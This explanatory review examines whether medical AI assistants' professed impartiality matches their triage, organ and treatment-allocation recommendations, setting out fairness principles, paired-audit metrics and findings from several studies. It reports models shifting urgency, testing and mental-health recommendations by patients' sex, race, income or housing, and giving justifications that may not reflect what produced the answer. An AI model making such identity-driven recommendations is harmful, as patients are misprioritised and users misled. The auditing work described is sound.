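# Stated impartiality and actual allocation decisions in medical AI assistants

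## What do medical AI assistants allocate, and what would impartiality require?

Medical AI assistants are programs that answer clinical questions, summarise patients' records and recommend what to do next. Most now run on a language model, which its developers train first to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model builds its answer piece by piece from probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

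Some of what medical AI assistants recommend affects who gets care, how soon, or how much of it. These recommendations are allocation decisions. Hospitals and researchers are trying out language models on several of them: whom an emergency department sees first, who receives a scarce organ, who enters a clinical trial, and who gets which treatment. When asked about fairness in such choices, the models usually reply that only clinical need should count. Their recommendations may or may not follow that principle. Researchers can test this by changing who the patient is, keeping the illness the same, and checking whether the recommendation changes. But medicine has several ideas of impartiality, and the result is clear only if the test specifies which one it uses.

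### Four decisions, and who makes them now

Triage nurses in American emergency departments usually sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians developed it in 1998, and 94% of US emergency departments use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four questions in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as intubation or defibrillation, is level 1. A patient who is likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will use. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. (Any number of blood tests counts as one resource,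 but a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two.) Finally, the nurse checks vital signs, and a racing pulse or low oxygen can move the patient to a more urgent level.

The scale's top levels measure danger and its bottom levels measure expected workload, and it leaves much to the nurse's judgement. In studies cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses' accuracy was 59% overall and about 43% on the high-risk question. Several studies also found bias. In Veterans Administration hospitals, for instance, Black patients got less urgent scores than white patients. An auditor who grades a model against nurses' past decisions is therefore treating some mistakes as correct answers.

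In the United States, the transplant team at a patient's hospital decides whether to put the patient forward for a donated organ. When an organ becomes available, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a federal contractor, runs software that discards incompatible candidates and ranks the rest according to Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) policy. Offers go down the ranking, and each patient's team has an hour to accept or decline, as UNOS describes in *Is it really a list?*. For kidneys, the ranking factors in UNOS's *How we match organs* include waiting time, survival benefit and whether the candidate is a child. For lungs, they include medical urgency and the likelihood of surviving five years after the transplant. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency behind the contract, describes the aim in *How Organ Allocation Works* as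 a balance between justice and medical utility, meaning more transplants and longer survival. Because a written policy fixes the ranking, a language model could influence allocation before or after that step, through advice on whether to list a patient or whether to accept an offer.

Trial screening has the most explicit rule of the four. A trial's protocol lists who may and may not enter, an ethics committee approves it, and research staff check patients' records against the list before asking for consent. Staff still have some discretion, because they choose whom to approach and some criteria call for judgment, such as a requirement that the patient be "able to comply" with the study's visits.

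Treatment choice has the loosest rule. A doctor recommends a treatment after considering guidelines and the patient's wishes, and the patient accepts or declines. Often an insurer or public payer has already narrowed the options. Scarcity is harder to see here because a scan for one patient doesn't visibly take a scan from another, but doctors' recommendations still determine how much care each patient gets.

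### What "impartial" means under each principle

In its minimal sense, impartiality means that only relevant facts about a patient count, but it is hard to decide which facts are relevant. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts the main proposals into four families. Some treat people equally, by lottery or by first come, first served. Some favour the worst off, meaning either the sickest or the youngest. Some maximise benefit, in lives or in years of life. The rest promote or reward social usefulness.

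Allocators can all be strictly impartial and still disagree about whom to treat, because they follow different principles. For example, three patients might need the only available treatment slot. A 45-year-old can wait some months and would gain 30 years of life from treatment. A 60-year-old will die this week without it and would gain six years. A 19-year-old can wait a few weeks and would gain three years. A lottery gives each patient a one-in-three chance, and considering prognosis would break its rules. An allocator seeking the greatest benefit must consider prognosis and would choose the 45-year-old. An allocator who gives priority to the worst off would choose the 60-year-old if "worst off" means sickest now, or the 19-year-old if it means having had the least life so far.

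Clinical need doesn't settle which patient to treat, because it can mean either how badly the patient will fare without treatment, which favors the 60-year-old, or how much good the treatment would do, which favors the 45-year-old. As Persad and colleagues write, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Biomedical facts can establish a prognosis, but how to act on it is an ethical question. Persad and colleagues also criticize some writers for counting prognosis as part of need, by describing a very sick person with a small chance of benefit as having no medical need. A promise to decide on clinical need alone therefore rules out less than it seems to.

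Public opinion doesn't settle what impartiality requires either. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan applied need, maximising and egalitarian principles to one imaginary rationing decision among four patients. Researchers had earlier put that decision to small groups of ordinary people, who seemed to want a combination of all three.

Working systems combine principles too. In 2009 Persad and colleagues described the American organ rules as a mixture of sickest first, waiting time and prognosis, weighted differently for each organ. They criticized the mixture, arguing that sickest first is a poor rule wherever the shortage is permanent, since a liver given to the person who is most ill today may be denied to someone with a slower disease who will end up worse off. They concede that the rule makes sense when scarcity is temporary. An emergency department is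 close to that case, because nearly everyone in the waiting room gets seen and staff mostly decide the order. Their own proposal for permanent shortages gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. They reply to the charge of ageism that everyone passes through every age, which is not true of race or sex.

These disagreements matter much more in some audits than in others. None of the principles gives any weight to a patient's name or race as such, so a recommendation that changes with the name alone violates all of them. Age, however, plays no part in a lottery, determines priority under youngest first, and affects the greatest benefit through life expectancy. A model that prefers the younger of two patients may be breaking the principle it stated or applying one the auditor didn't have in mind. The same is true of preferences based on disability or on past smoking or drinking.

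### Four ways to profess a principle

A professed principle can reach the reader by quite different routes, and what counts as breaking it depends on the route.

Sometimes the model is answering a question about its values. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models whether it is fair to give a kidney to one patient because of the other patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet. They also asked the models to allocate the kidney, so that they could compare the general answer with the particular choice. The general answer is a statement about fairness in the abstract, and its link to any later decision needs testing.

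A prompt can also instruct a model to be impartial. In *EquiTriage*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran five models on emergency triage cases, and in one condition the prompt told the model to use only indicators of clinical severity and not to let demographics influence its judgement. If the recommendation still varies with the patient's sex, the model has failed to follow the prompt writer's instruction, which is a more ordinary fault than violating a principle it stated itself. A hospital can test for this failure directly.

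With the ordinary prompt in the same study, the model had to give an ESI level and a brief justification. A justification that cites the pulse and blood pressure implies that the model based the level on them. It may have, but the model generates the justification in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that the justification describes what produced the level.

Finally, a developer may describe its product as fair in marketing or technical documentation, even if the model's output contains no such claim. The developer's claim is about behaviour across many cases, and it usually rests on whichever test of fairness the developer chose.

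Evidence against one of these is not necessarily evidence against another. A model could call a lottery the fairest method in conversation and then rank patients by urgency under a hospital's triage prompt without being inconsistent. But it would be inconsistent if it cited urgency as its reason and then ranked two equally urgent patients differently because one is named Keisha.

### How auditors measure a difference

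The basic method is the paired audit, which runs the same clinical case in versions that differ only in the patient's identity and compares the outputs. Young and Matthews built theirs from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each case listed the patient's name, age, gender, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. For the second version, they swapped the gender, drew a new first name from the same racial group, and left everything else unchanged. They excluded 22 cases in which the swap made no medical sense, such as prostate complaints, leaving 9,346 pairs.

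The idea behind this design is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. They consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Their definition is causal and more demanding than the audit, because someone who had always belonged to another group might have had a different job, different doctors and a different medical record. A paired audit changes the group label but keeps the record the same. It can show that the label makes no difference, but not whether the record already reflects unequal treatment.

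In an invented example, an auditor runs 1,000 cases twice, once with a woman as the patient and once with a man. The assistant assigns different ESI levels in 120 of the pairs, always one level apart. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the recommendation changes when only identity changes, is therefore 12%.

Suppose the flips split evenly, with the woman getting the less urgent level in 60 pairs and the man in the other 60. The average difference between women and men is then (60 − 60) / 1,000, or zero. This satisfies group parity, meaning equal average recommendations across groups, even though in 120 cases the patient's place in the queue depended on which version the model was given. An auditor who looked only at averages would miss those cases.

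Now suppose 90 of the flipped pairs disfavour women and 30 favour them. The directional ratio, which is the number of flipped pairs favouring one group divided by the number favouring the other, rises from 1 to 3. The average gap becomes (90 − 30) / 1,000, or 0.06 of a level. This looks negligible on a five-level scale because the average includes the 880 unchanged pairs. A reader who sees only the gap will miss that women fared worse in three out of four flipped pairs.

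Some of those flips would have happened even without a change of identity. The retest floor measures this random variation as the share of recommendations that change when an identical case is run twice. With a floor of 4%, about 40 of the 1,000 pairs would have flipped at random. That leaves roughly 80 flips, or 8%, that identity could explain, though this is approximate because a random change can also cancel a real one. Random flips should favor men and women equally, so about 20 of the 40 should fall on each side. Subtracting them changes the split from 90–30 to 70–10.

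| Measure | Even split | Lopsided split |
|---|---|---|
| Flips against women and against men | 60 and 60 | 90 and 30 |
| Flip rate | 12% | 12% |
| Directional ratio | 1 | 3 |
| Average gap | 0 | 0.06 levels |
| Flips left after a 4% retest floor | 40 and 40 | 70 and 10 |
| Directional ratio among those | 1 | 7 |

Random variation makes a model look more sensitive to identity, and more even-handed in that sensitivity, than it is, without changing the average gap. If the noise floor were 12% instead of 4%, noise alone could explain the even split but not the 90-to-30 split, because a fair coin tossed 120 times almost never lands that unevenly.

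The floor is therefore worth measuring on the same model and set-up as the audit. Young and Matthews ran 500 cases twice through one of their five models, with its randomness setting at zero, and found two changes in 499 usable pairs, a floor of 0.4%. They cautioned that two events give a shaky estimate, that the retest used a different hosting service from the main run, and that they had no such figure for the other four models. Their working rule, fixed in advance, was to attribute a flip rate below 5% to chance and to treat one above 15% as systematic bias.

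Testing calibration doesn't require pairs. A model is calibrated if patients with the same score or urgency level have the same rate of outcomes in every group. For triage, one can take the patients whom the model placed at level 3 and compare the percentages of women and men whom the hospital later admitted. Young and Matthews did this at every level and considered the result acceptable if the largest difference was under three percentage points. A model can pass this check and still fail a paired audit, as one of theirs did. Flips affect a minority of cases, while the admission rate averages over every patient at that level, so an imbalance among the flips can be too diluted to detect.

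### When a difference is not a breach

Age and sex are sometimes clinically relevant. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to place a baby in its first 28 days at triage level 2 or higher if its temperature is above 38 °C, a rule that does not apply to adults. A pregnant patient with a systolic blood pressure above 150 goes to level 2 even without other symptoms. Pain low on one side of the abdomen raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy or a twisted ovary in patients who have ovaries. A model is right to change its recommendation when an auditor changes the patient's sex in a case like that.

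Chest pain is a less clear case. Heart trouble can show up as fatigue, nausea or weakness without the classic pain, and the handbook advises nurses to pay close attention to female patients for that reason. So a model isn't necessarily wrong to change the urgency level when the patient's sex changes, but the advice favours more caution with women and gives little support for assigning the woman the less urgent level.

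At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*. Medical societies have recently removed race from the equations for kidney function, lung function and cardiovascular risk. Two societies kept it in the equations for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures, because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much and they thought the loss unfair to underserved patients. The old kidney function equation delayed when some Black patients began to accrue waiting time for a transplant, and in 2023 the OPTN ordered transplant programmes to restore that time. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* associated the correction with higher transplant rates among Black patients, as HealthDay reported in *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black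 Individuals* (2026). An auditor who required the same treatment for every race would have had to object to this correction, because it restored time only to Black patients.

Fairness measures can also conflict for purely arithmetical reasons. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated prediction cannot have equal error rates in both, apart from degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. For example, a model might label patients "urgent" or "not urgent" in two groups of 100 people. In group A, it labels 50 people urgent, of whom 40 need admission, as do 5 of the other 50. In group B, it labels 20 people urgent, of whom 16 need admission, as do 8 of the other 80. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of "urgent" patients and 10% of the rest need admission in both groups. But it misses 5 of the 45 people who need admission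 in group A (11%) and 8 of the 24 in group B (33%).

No amount of tinkering removes the problem, because the quantities are tied together:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who need admission, v is the share of "urgent" labels that are correct, and m is the share of patients needing admission whom the model misses. If v is equal across two groups with different p, the false-alarm rate and m cannot both be equal, so somebody has to choose which equality matters more.

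This conflict also arose in lung function testing, though it went unnamed. A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out, and doctors compare the result with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For years, many doctors also used separate expected values for each race. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, race-specific scores satisfy group parity because they average the same for Black and white patients, but the same score then indicates different risks of death depending on race. Scores from a single shared reference differ by race but are much closer to calibrated, meaning that a given score indicates a similar risk for both groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi think the shared reference is probably right for treatment, since a score should indicate the same risk for everyone. In hiring, however, a shared reference could lead employers to reject healthy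 Black applicants because of low readings. American safety rules on cotton dust required an adjustment for race in 1978 to prevent this.

Chouldechova's result does not justify flips, though, because it depends on two groups differing in how often the outcome occurs. In a paired audit, the two versions describe the same case, with the same vital signs and history, so the result does not require a model to answer differently when the name changes.

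A system can have a zero flip rate and still disadvantage patients of one race. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. It had no access to race, so swapping the race on every file would have changed none of its decisions. Its designers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had a harder time getting care, so the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. Its predictions were fairly well calibrated for cost, but at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected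 for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

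## Does a triage recommendation change when only the patient's identity changes?

Language models often change a triage recommendation when only the patient's identity changes. The average shifts are mostly small, and their direction varies. Some models rate women as less urgent than men with the same symptoms, and others rate them as more urgent. Both audits that varied the patient's race across many models found that several models rate Black patients as more urgent.

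### Nine models and 32 backgrounds

In the largest audit, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients.

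According to a later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients than for the reference group. The review reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups.

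An earlier, smaller round of the same project shows more clearly how large the shifts in urgency were. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Nine other models then read each case in 24 versions, 23 with an identity label and one without. The models answered four questions: whether the patient was urgent, which tests to run, where to treat the patient (from home to intensive care), and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

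Across the nine models combined, labelling a patient Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 (non-urgent) to 1 (urgent). That is 15 to 18 extra "urgent" ratings per 1,000 patients. Only two models showed a significant difference in urgency individually. Labels changed mental health recommendations much more, and did so in every model. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for unhoused patients than for patients without a label. Seven models changed where they would treat some groups, with the largest shift towards admission for unhoused patients, and four changed the tests they would run. In this round, the evidence was weakest for urgency and strongest for mental health.

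Random variation matters little here because most of it cancels out in an average over 500 cases. The number of comparisons is a bigger concern. With 23 groups, nine models and four questions, there are 828 comparisons, and about 40 could appear significant by chance at a 5% threshold. The published study corrected for this, and the review reports that the study's main patterns remained after the correction.

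The labels themselves are harder to defend, because a triage note would rarely record that a patient with a sprained wrist is bisexual or has a high income. People seldom mention irrelevant facts, so a model trained on human writing may treat an unusual label as a hint that it is relevant. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, an earlier test of one model, made the hint explicit by adding the sentence "Notice that the patient in the vignette is Black." If a model's answer then changes, the instruction to notice may be the cause.

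This objection weakens the findings on sexual orientation and income most. It applies less to homelessness, which emergency notes often mention, though the difference in recommendations there may be partly justified, since a hospital can have good reason to admit someone who has nowhere to recover. The objection doesn't apply to sex, which every emergency record includes.

### The same hospital record with a different sex

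In *EquiTriage*, Young and Matthews changed only the patient's sex and first name. Their Boston records came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of about 425,000 emergency visits. The database contains no names, so they took first names from Social Security and census lists. They balanced the sample across ESI levels and eight kinds of complaint, which made the most urgent patients about three times as common as in the real department.

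The table gives their results with the ordinary prompt. A directional ratio above 1 means more flips went against women than against men. The last column combines the flip rate and the directional ratio into a net tilt. If the ratio is r, then r / (r + 1) of the flips go against women and 1 / (r + 1) against men, so the net tilt is the flip rate multiplied by (r − 1) / (r + 1). For DeepSeek-V3.1 this is 12.0 × 1.15 / 3.15, or 4.4 pairs in every 100.

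| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio (95% interval) | Net tilt per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 4.4 against women |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.7 against women |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.5 against women |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 0.5 against men |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 1.8 against men |

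Much of the flipping may be noise. Only Gemini has a retest floor, but Young and Matthews also ran all five models on cases without the name, age or sex. Removing these details should make the two versions of each pair identical, so any remaining flips are random. On those cases Gemini flipped in 0.5% of pairs and GPT-4.1-Nano in 4.8%, well below their rates in the table. DeepSeek flipped in 11.9%, Mistral in 13.5% and Nemotron in 63.5%. These rates are only a rough floor, because a model's recommendations may be less stable without the patient's age. But the last three models seem to flip about as often on identical cases as they do when the patient's sex changes, so their flip rates are poor evidence that sex affects their recommendations.

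The direction of the flips is better evidence than their total. When the text was identical, DeepSeek's flips split evenly (a ratio of 1.00), as noise should. When the patient's sex was visible, more than two flips went against women for each one against men. The total can stay near 12% because a real effect pushes borderline cases one way, which creates some flips against women and prevents some against men.

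Judging the models by flip rate alone would therefore single out the wrong model. Only Nemotron exceeds the 15% threshold that Young and Matthews set for systematic bias, but its tilt is less than half the size of DeepSeek's and about the same size as Gemini's, which is in the opposite direction.

The imbalance against women was largest for chest pain. Gemini had 4.83 flips against women for each one against men, and DeepSeek had 91 against women and 10 against men. Clinical reasons for treating the sexes differently don't explain this, because they favour more caution with women when heart trouble is suspected.

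The models also don't simply reproduce the known failings of human care. Among patients hospitalised with a heart attack, younger women fare worst compared with men of the same age. Gemini's ratio was instead higher in older patients, at 2.13 for those over 65 and 0.91 for those aged 18 to 44. Young and Matthews suggest that models may be more likely to attribute symptoms to a harmless cause, such as muscle pain or anxiety, when the patient is an older woman, but they didn't test this.

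### Is it the name or the sex?

Because the main audit changed the name and the sex together, Young and Matthews ran two more tests on DeepSeek and Gemini. One changed only the patient's stated sex, from "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The other changed only the name, replacing Keisha, for example, with Aaliyah, a name from the same sex and racial group.

DeepSeek's recommendations changed with the patient's sex. Changing only the sex gave a directional ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name gave 1.02. Changing both gave 2.15, so a matching name seems to strengthen the effect of sex without having an effect of its own.

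Gemini's results are odder because the tilt against women appeared only when both the sex and the name changed. Changing the sex alone gave a ratio of 1.00, and changing the name alone gave 0.82. Each single change also produced more flips (19.2% and 18.5%) than the double change (11.7%). Young and Matthews take this to mean that the model responds to a coherent gendered identity, and that its answers are more stable when the name fits the sex. The pattern could also come from the hosting, because they ran the single changes on a different service from the main audit, and a change of host can alter a model's answers even when the text stays the same. All of DeepSeek's runs used one host, so its results are easier to trust.

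### How a calibrated model can still disadvantage women

DeepSeek had the strongest tilt against women and also tied with Gemini for the best calibration by sex. Among the patients it placed at level 2, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men. At level 3, the hospital had admitted 43% of each. The largest difference at any level was 1.3 percentage points.

An example using those admission rates shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model puts 1,000 women at level 3, of whom 430 need admission. It then moves another 40 women from level 2 down to level 3 only because they are women. If they are typical of level 2, about 23 of them need admission. The admission rate for women at level 3 rises from 43.0% (430 of 1,000) to 43.6% (453 of 1,040). An auditor who allows a gap of three points will see nothing wrong, although 40 women are waiting longer than they should. The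 real change would probably be smaller, because the patients who flip tend to be borderline cases whose risk lies between the two levels.

A hospital that checked only calibration would therefore pass DeepSeek. So would one that checked only accuracy, because Gemini and DeepSeek, the two models with a clear bias against women, agreed most closely with the nurses' original ratings.

### What the nurses' own decisions look like

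Models that rate women as less urgent may have learned to do so from human decisions. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a model to look for this bias in nurses' decisions. They trained Mistral NeMo 12B on triage decisions recorded by nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital, until it matched those decisions about as well as one triage expert matches another. A second model then rewrote 72,444 other records as if each patient were of the other sex, and the trained model scored both versions. Because the trained model imitates the nurses, a difference between its two scores suggests a difference in how nurses rate men and women.

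The imitation rated the female version as less urgent slightly more often than it did the male version, a net difference of 1.1 per 100 pairs. The researchers repeated the test with records from the Boston database and found a net difference of 2.2 per 100 pairs. In both sets of records, the difference was largest among patients of moderate urgency and negligible among the most critical.

Young and Matthews describe their results as substantially larger than the Bordeaux team's earlier figure of about 2.1%, but they are comparing a ratio among flipped pairs with a net rate across all pairs. Measured the same way, Gemini is about as skewed as the nurses' records, with a tilt of 1.7 that falls between the two hospitals' figures. DeepSeek is noticeably more skewed, with a tilt of 4.4, twice the higher hospital's figure.

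Two findings suggest that the imitation reflects the nurses rather than an artefact of the method. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed all signs of sex from the Boston records and retrained the model, the average difference between its scores for men and women fell from 0.033 of a level to almost nothing. In Bordeaux, the tilt appeared in cases handled by female nurses and nearly vanished in cases handled by male nurses. An arbitrary quirk of the model would be unlikely to vary with the nurse's sex. Even so, the method can't capture what nurses saw but didn't write down. Guerra-Adames and colleagues calculate that a 1.1-point tilt across France would mean about 110,000 more women rated less urgent each year, but they warn that the number "should carry little practical weight", because nobody has linked the shift to longer waits or worse outcomes.

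The Bordeaux study also helps answer the complaint that audit cases are too short. The cases in *EquiTriage* leave out how the patient looks, breathes, walks and talks, which a nurse notices within seconds, and Young and Matthews acknowledge that their audit doesn't measure real triage. They also argue that bias in such a spare setting is a lower bound on bias in a fuller one, but extra clinical detail could just as easily reduce the influence of the patient's sex. The Bordeaux records included nurses' free-text notes, and a small bias against women remained, so short cases are not the only reason for the bias. A general-purpose model might still be less biased with fuller notes than it was in *EquiTriage*.

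### Sex and race together

*EquiTriage* kept each patient's race the same, so it can't show whether a model would rate a Black patient differently from a white one. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) varied both race and sex in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. They wrote 12 versions of each of 205 cases from the public part of the same Boston database, covering two sexes and six racial groups. After dropping records with too little information, they tested seven models on the remaining 2,280 versions. They gave race as a category, much as electronic health records do, so these labels are more realistic than most of those in the Mount Sinai audit.

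Race made a significant difference in five of the seven models. The table shows the average ESI level for Black and white patients. A lower level means a more urgent case.

| Model | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.47 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.58 | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4o | 2.93 | 3.05 | 3.02 | 3.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.33 | 2.73 |
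| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.71 | 3.10 | 2.52 | 3.00 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 2.90 | 2.83 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| o3-mini | 2.88 | 2.86 | 2.87 | 2.88 |

The first five models rated Black patients as more urgent than white patients of the same sex, by a few hundredths of a level to almost half a level. The last two showed no significant difference by race or sex. Three models (GPT-4o-mini and both Claude models) also rated women as significantly more urgent than men, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini-3-Flash did the opposite in *EquiTriage*. Both audits used records from the same hospital, so the disagreement probably comes more from the choice of model than from the patients.

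GPT-4o-mini had the widest gap, with an average of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men. White men came last in two models and tied for last in a third, but GPT-4o gave the lowest priority to American Indian patients and Claude 3 Haiku gave it to American Indian men. These averages don't support Lee and colleagues' claim that white men were the least preferred group in all the models. The audit shows that several models favour some groups, but not that they share one ranking. It is also small, and its models date from early 2025 or before. The two models that showed no significant differences are good evidence that such gaps are avoidable.

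### Tools that patients use themselves

The audits so far tested models that a hospital might use internally. Many people also type their symptoms into consumer products, where no nurse checks the answer before they read it.

In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) tested Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI in March 2026. They entered the same four sets of symptoms for "John" and "Jane", both in their forties. Two sets suggested a heart attack, one with chest pressure and one without. Of the other two, one suggested a blood clot in the lung and the other a panic attack.

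The ranking or probability of possible diagnoses differed between John and Jane in nine of the 12 comparisons. The differences favored John in some cases and Jane in others. With chest pressure, Isabel listed a heart attack first for John and third for Jane, but it did the opposite when there was no chest pressure.

The strangest result came from Docus AI, in the case of the heart attack without chest pressure. It gave John a high probability of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and described such symptoms as occurring "especially in males". It gave Jane a moderate probability for the same symptoms and described them as occurring "especially in women". It called immediate medical attention crucial for John and prompt evaluation important for Jane. The explanation changed to match the patient's sex, but Jane got the lower estimate even though women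 are more likely than men to have a heart attack without chest pressure.

These results justify a larger study and little more. Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered each case only once and always tested John first. They had no measure of how much the answers vary when the same case is repeated, so nobody can say how many of the nine differences would also have appeared if John's cases had been entered twice. They acknowledge this and describe their findings as hypothesis-generating.

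A more careful study found no significant effect of identity in ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 cases, each under 16 conditions that varied the patient's race and sex, among other things. The product gave advice that was not urgent enough to 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. That difference could easily be chance, because the data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them.

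Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the product resists the biases that earlier studies found in general-purpose models. Their interval is too wide to support that conclusion, because a tilt as large as DeepSeek's would fall well within it. In one case, a young man with a dangerous complication of diabetes, the product underrated the emergency in one of eight responses when he was white and in four of eight when he was Black. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

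In ChatGPT Health, ordinary triage errors are a far bigger danger to patients than any difference between groups that the same study could detect. The product underrated the urgency in 52% of its responses to clear emergencies, whoever the patient was. In borderline cases, adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%.

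### Is a higher rating for Black patients a harm?

Human triage has tended to err by giving Black patients less urgent ratings and longer waits. When a model gives Black patients a more urgent rating, it could be doing harm, making up for a known injustice, or overcorrecting.

Rating some groups as more urgent is arguably harmful because staff can see only so many people at once, so moving one patient forward delays others who, if their notes are identical, are no less ill. Extra care can also harm the patients who receive it. Invasive procedures carry risks, and an unnecessary mental health assessment can lead a doctor to blame a physical complaint on the patient's state of mind. In the Mount Sinai audit, models recommended more of these procedures and assessments for the same groups they rated as more urgent. They also recommended fewer scans for low-income patients, so they did not consistently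 recommend more care for disadvantaged people.

One argument for letting identity change the recommendation is that patients with identical notes may not be equally ill. Sjoding and colleagues showed in 2020 that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low levels more often in Black patients than in white patients. A Black patient with a reading of 93% may therefore be sicker than a white patient with the same reading. Staff may also have recorded a pain score that was too low. If so, a model that gives the Black patient a more urgent level could be estimating the risk correctly, and a paired audit would wrongly count this as bias. Overestimating urgency is also safer for the patient than underestimating it. Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that many triage systems deliberately rate patients a little too high to avoid missing someone who is about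 to deteriorate, so raising the urgency for one group is not equivalent to lowering it for another.

Correcting for misleading records is a good reason for some adjustments, but the audits give little sign that models are doing this. A correction should be largest where records are known to mislead, such as for breathing problems, and none of the audits shows that pattern. It should also be similar in size in every model that reads the same notes, but Lee and colleagues found gaps between Black and white men that ranged from zero to almost half a level, and GPT-4o-mini favoured Native Hawaiian women most. In the first round of the Mount Sinai project, a language model invented the patients, so they had no hidden illness to correct for.

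Lee and colleagues lean towards overcorrection as the explanation. They suggest that the later stage of training, which is meant partly to stop a model from producing offensive or discriminatory text, may also lead it to favour groups it has learned to treat carefully. This would explain why the racial gaps run against the usual disparities in health care. It fits less well with *EquiTriage*, because DeepSeek and Gemini-3-Flash have also had such training and still rate women as less urgent. Lee and colleagues didn't test the idea, which would require running the same pairs through a model before and after the later stage of its training.

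On present evidence, overcorrection explains the racial gaps more plausibly than correction does, and it affects the patients who move back in the queue just as any other bias would. The size of the problem is less certain. An extra 15 to 18 urgent ratings per 1,000 patients would be hard to notice in a busy department, while a shift of half a level for every Black or white patient would reorder the waiting room. To rule out correction, researchers would need to check whether Black patients go on to need intensive care or die more often than white patients whose notes look the same. Lee and colleagues' 205 cases are too few for that, but the full Boston database covers hundreds of thousands of visits and links many of them to patients' later outcomes.

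## Whom do models choose when two patients need one organ or treatment slot?

When two patients need one organ, language models usually favour the younger patient and the lighter drinker, and a given model tends to make the same choice every time. If the patients differ only in past behaviour that may have caused the illness, recent models mostly decide at random, the method they also describe as fair. The evidence on race and sex is less settled. One audit found a strong preference for Indigenous, Black and Asian patients over white ones, while another found that sex made no difference to the choices of any of the four models it tested.

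### How a forced choice differs from a score

In the triage audits, a model rated one patient at a time, and researchers compared the ratings afterwards. In a forced choice, the model reads about both patients and has to pick one, which magnifies small preferences. Suppose a model slightly favours younger patients. On a five-level urgency scale, it would nearly always give a 40-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same symptoms the same level, so the preference would hardly show. If the model has to choose between them, the same preference can decide every case. A model that picks one group 80% of the time in forced choices is therefore not necessarily more biased than a triage model with a flip rate of 12%.

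The design also draws attention to any difference between the patients. If only race differs, a model may treat it as relevant because nothing else in the prompt could settle the question. Exact ties are rare on real waiting lists, so these tests are better evidence of how a model breaks ties than of how it would treat a typical pair of patients.

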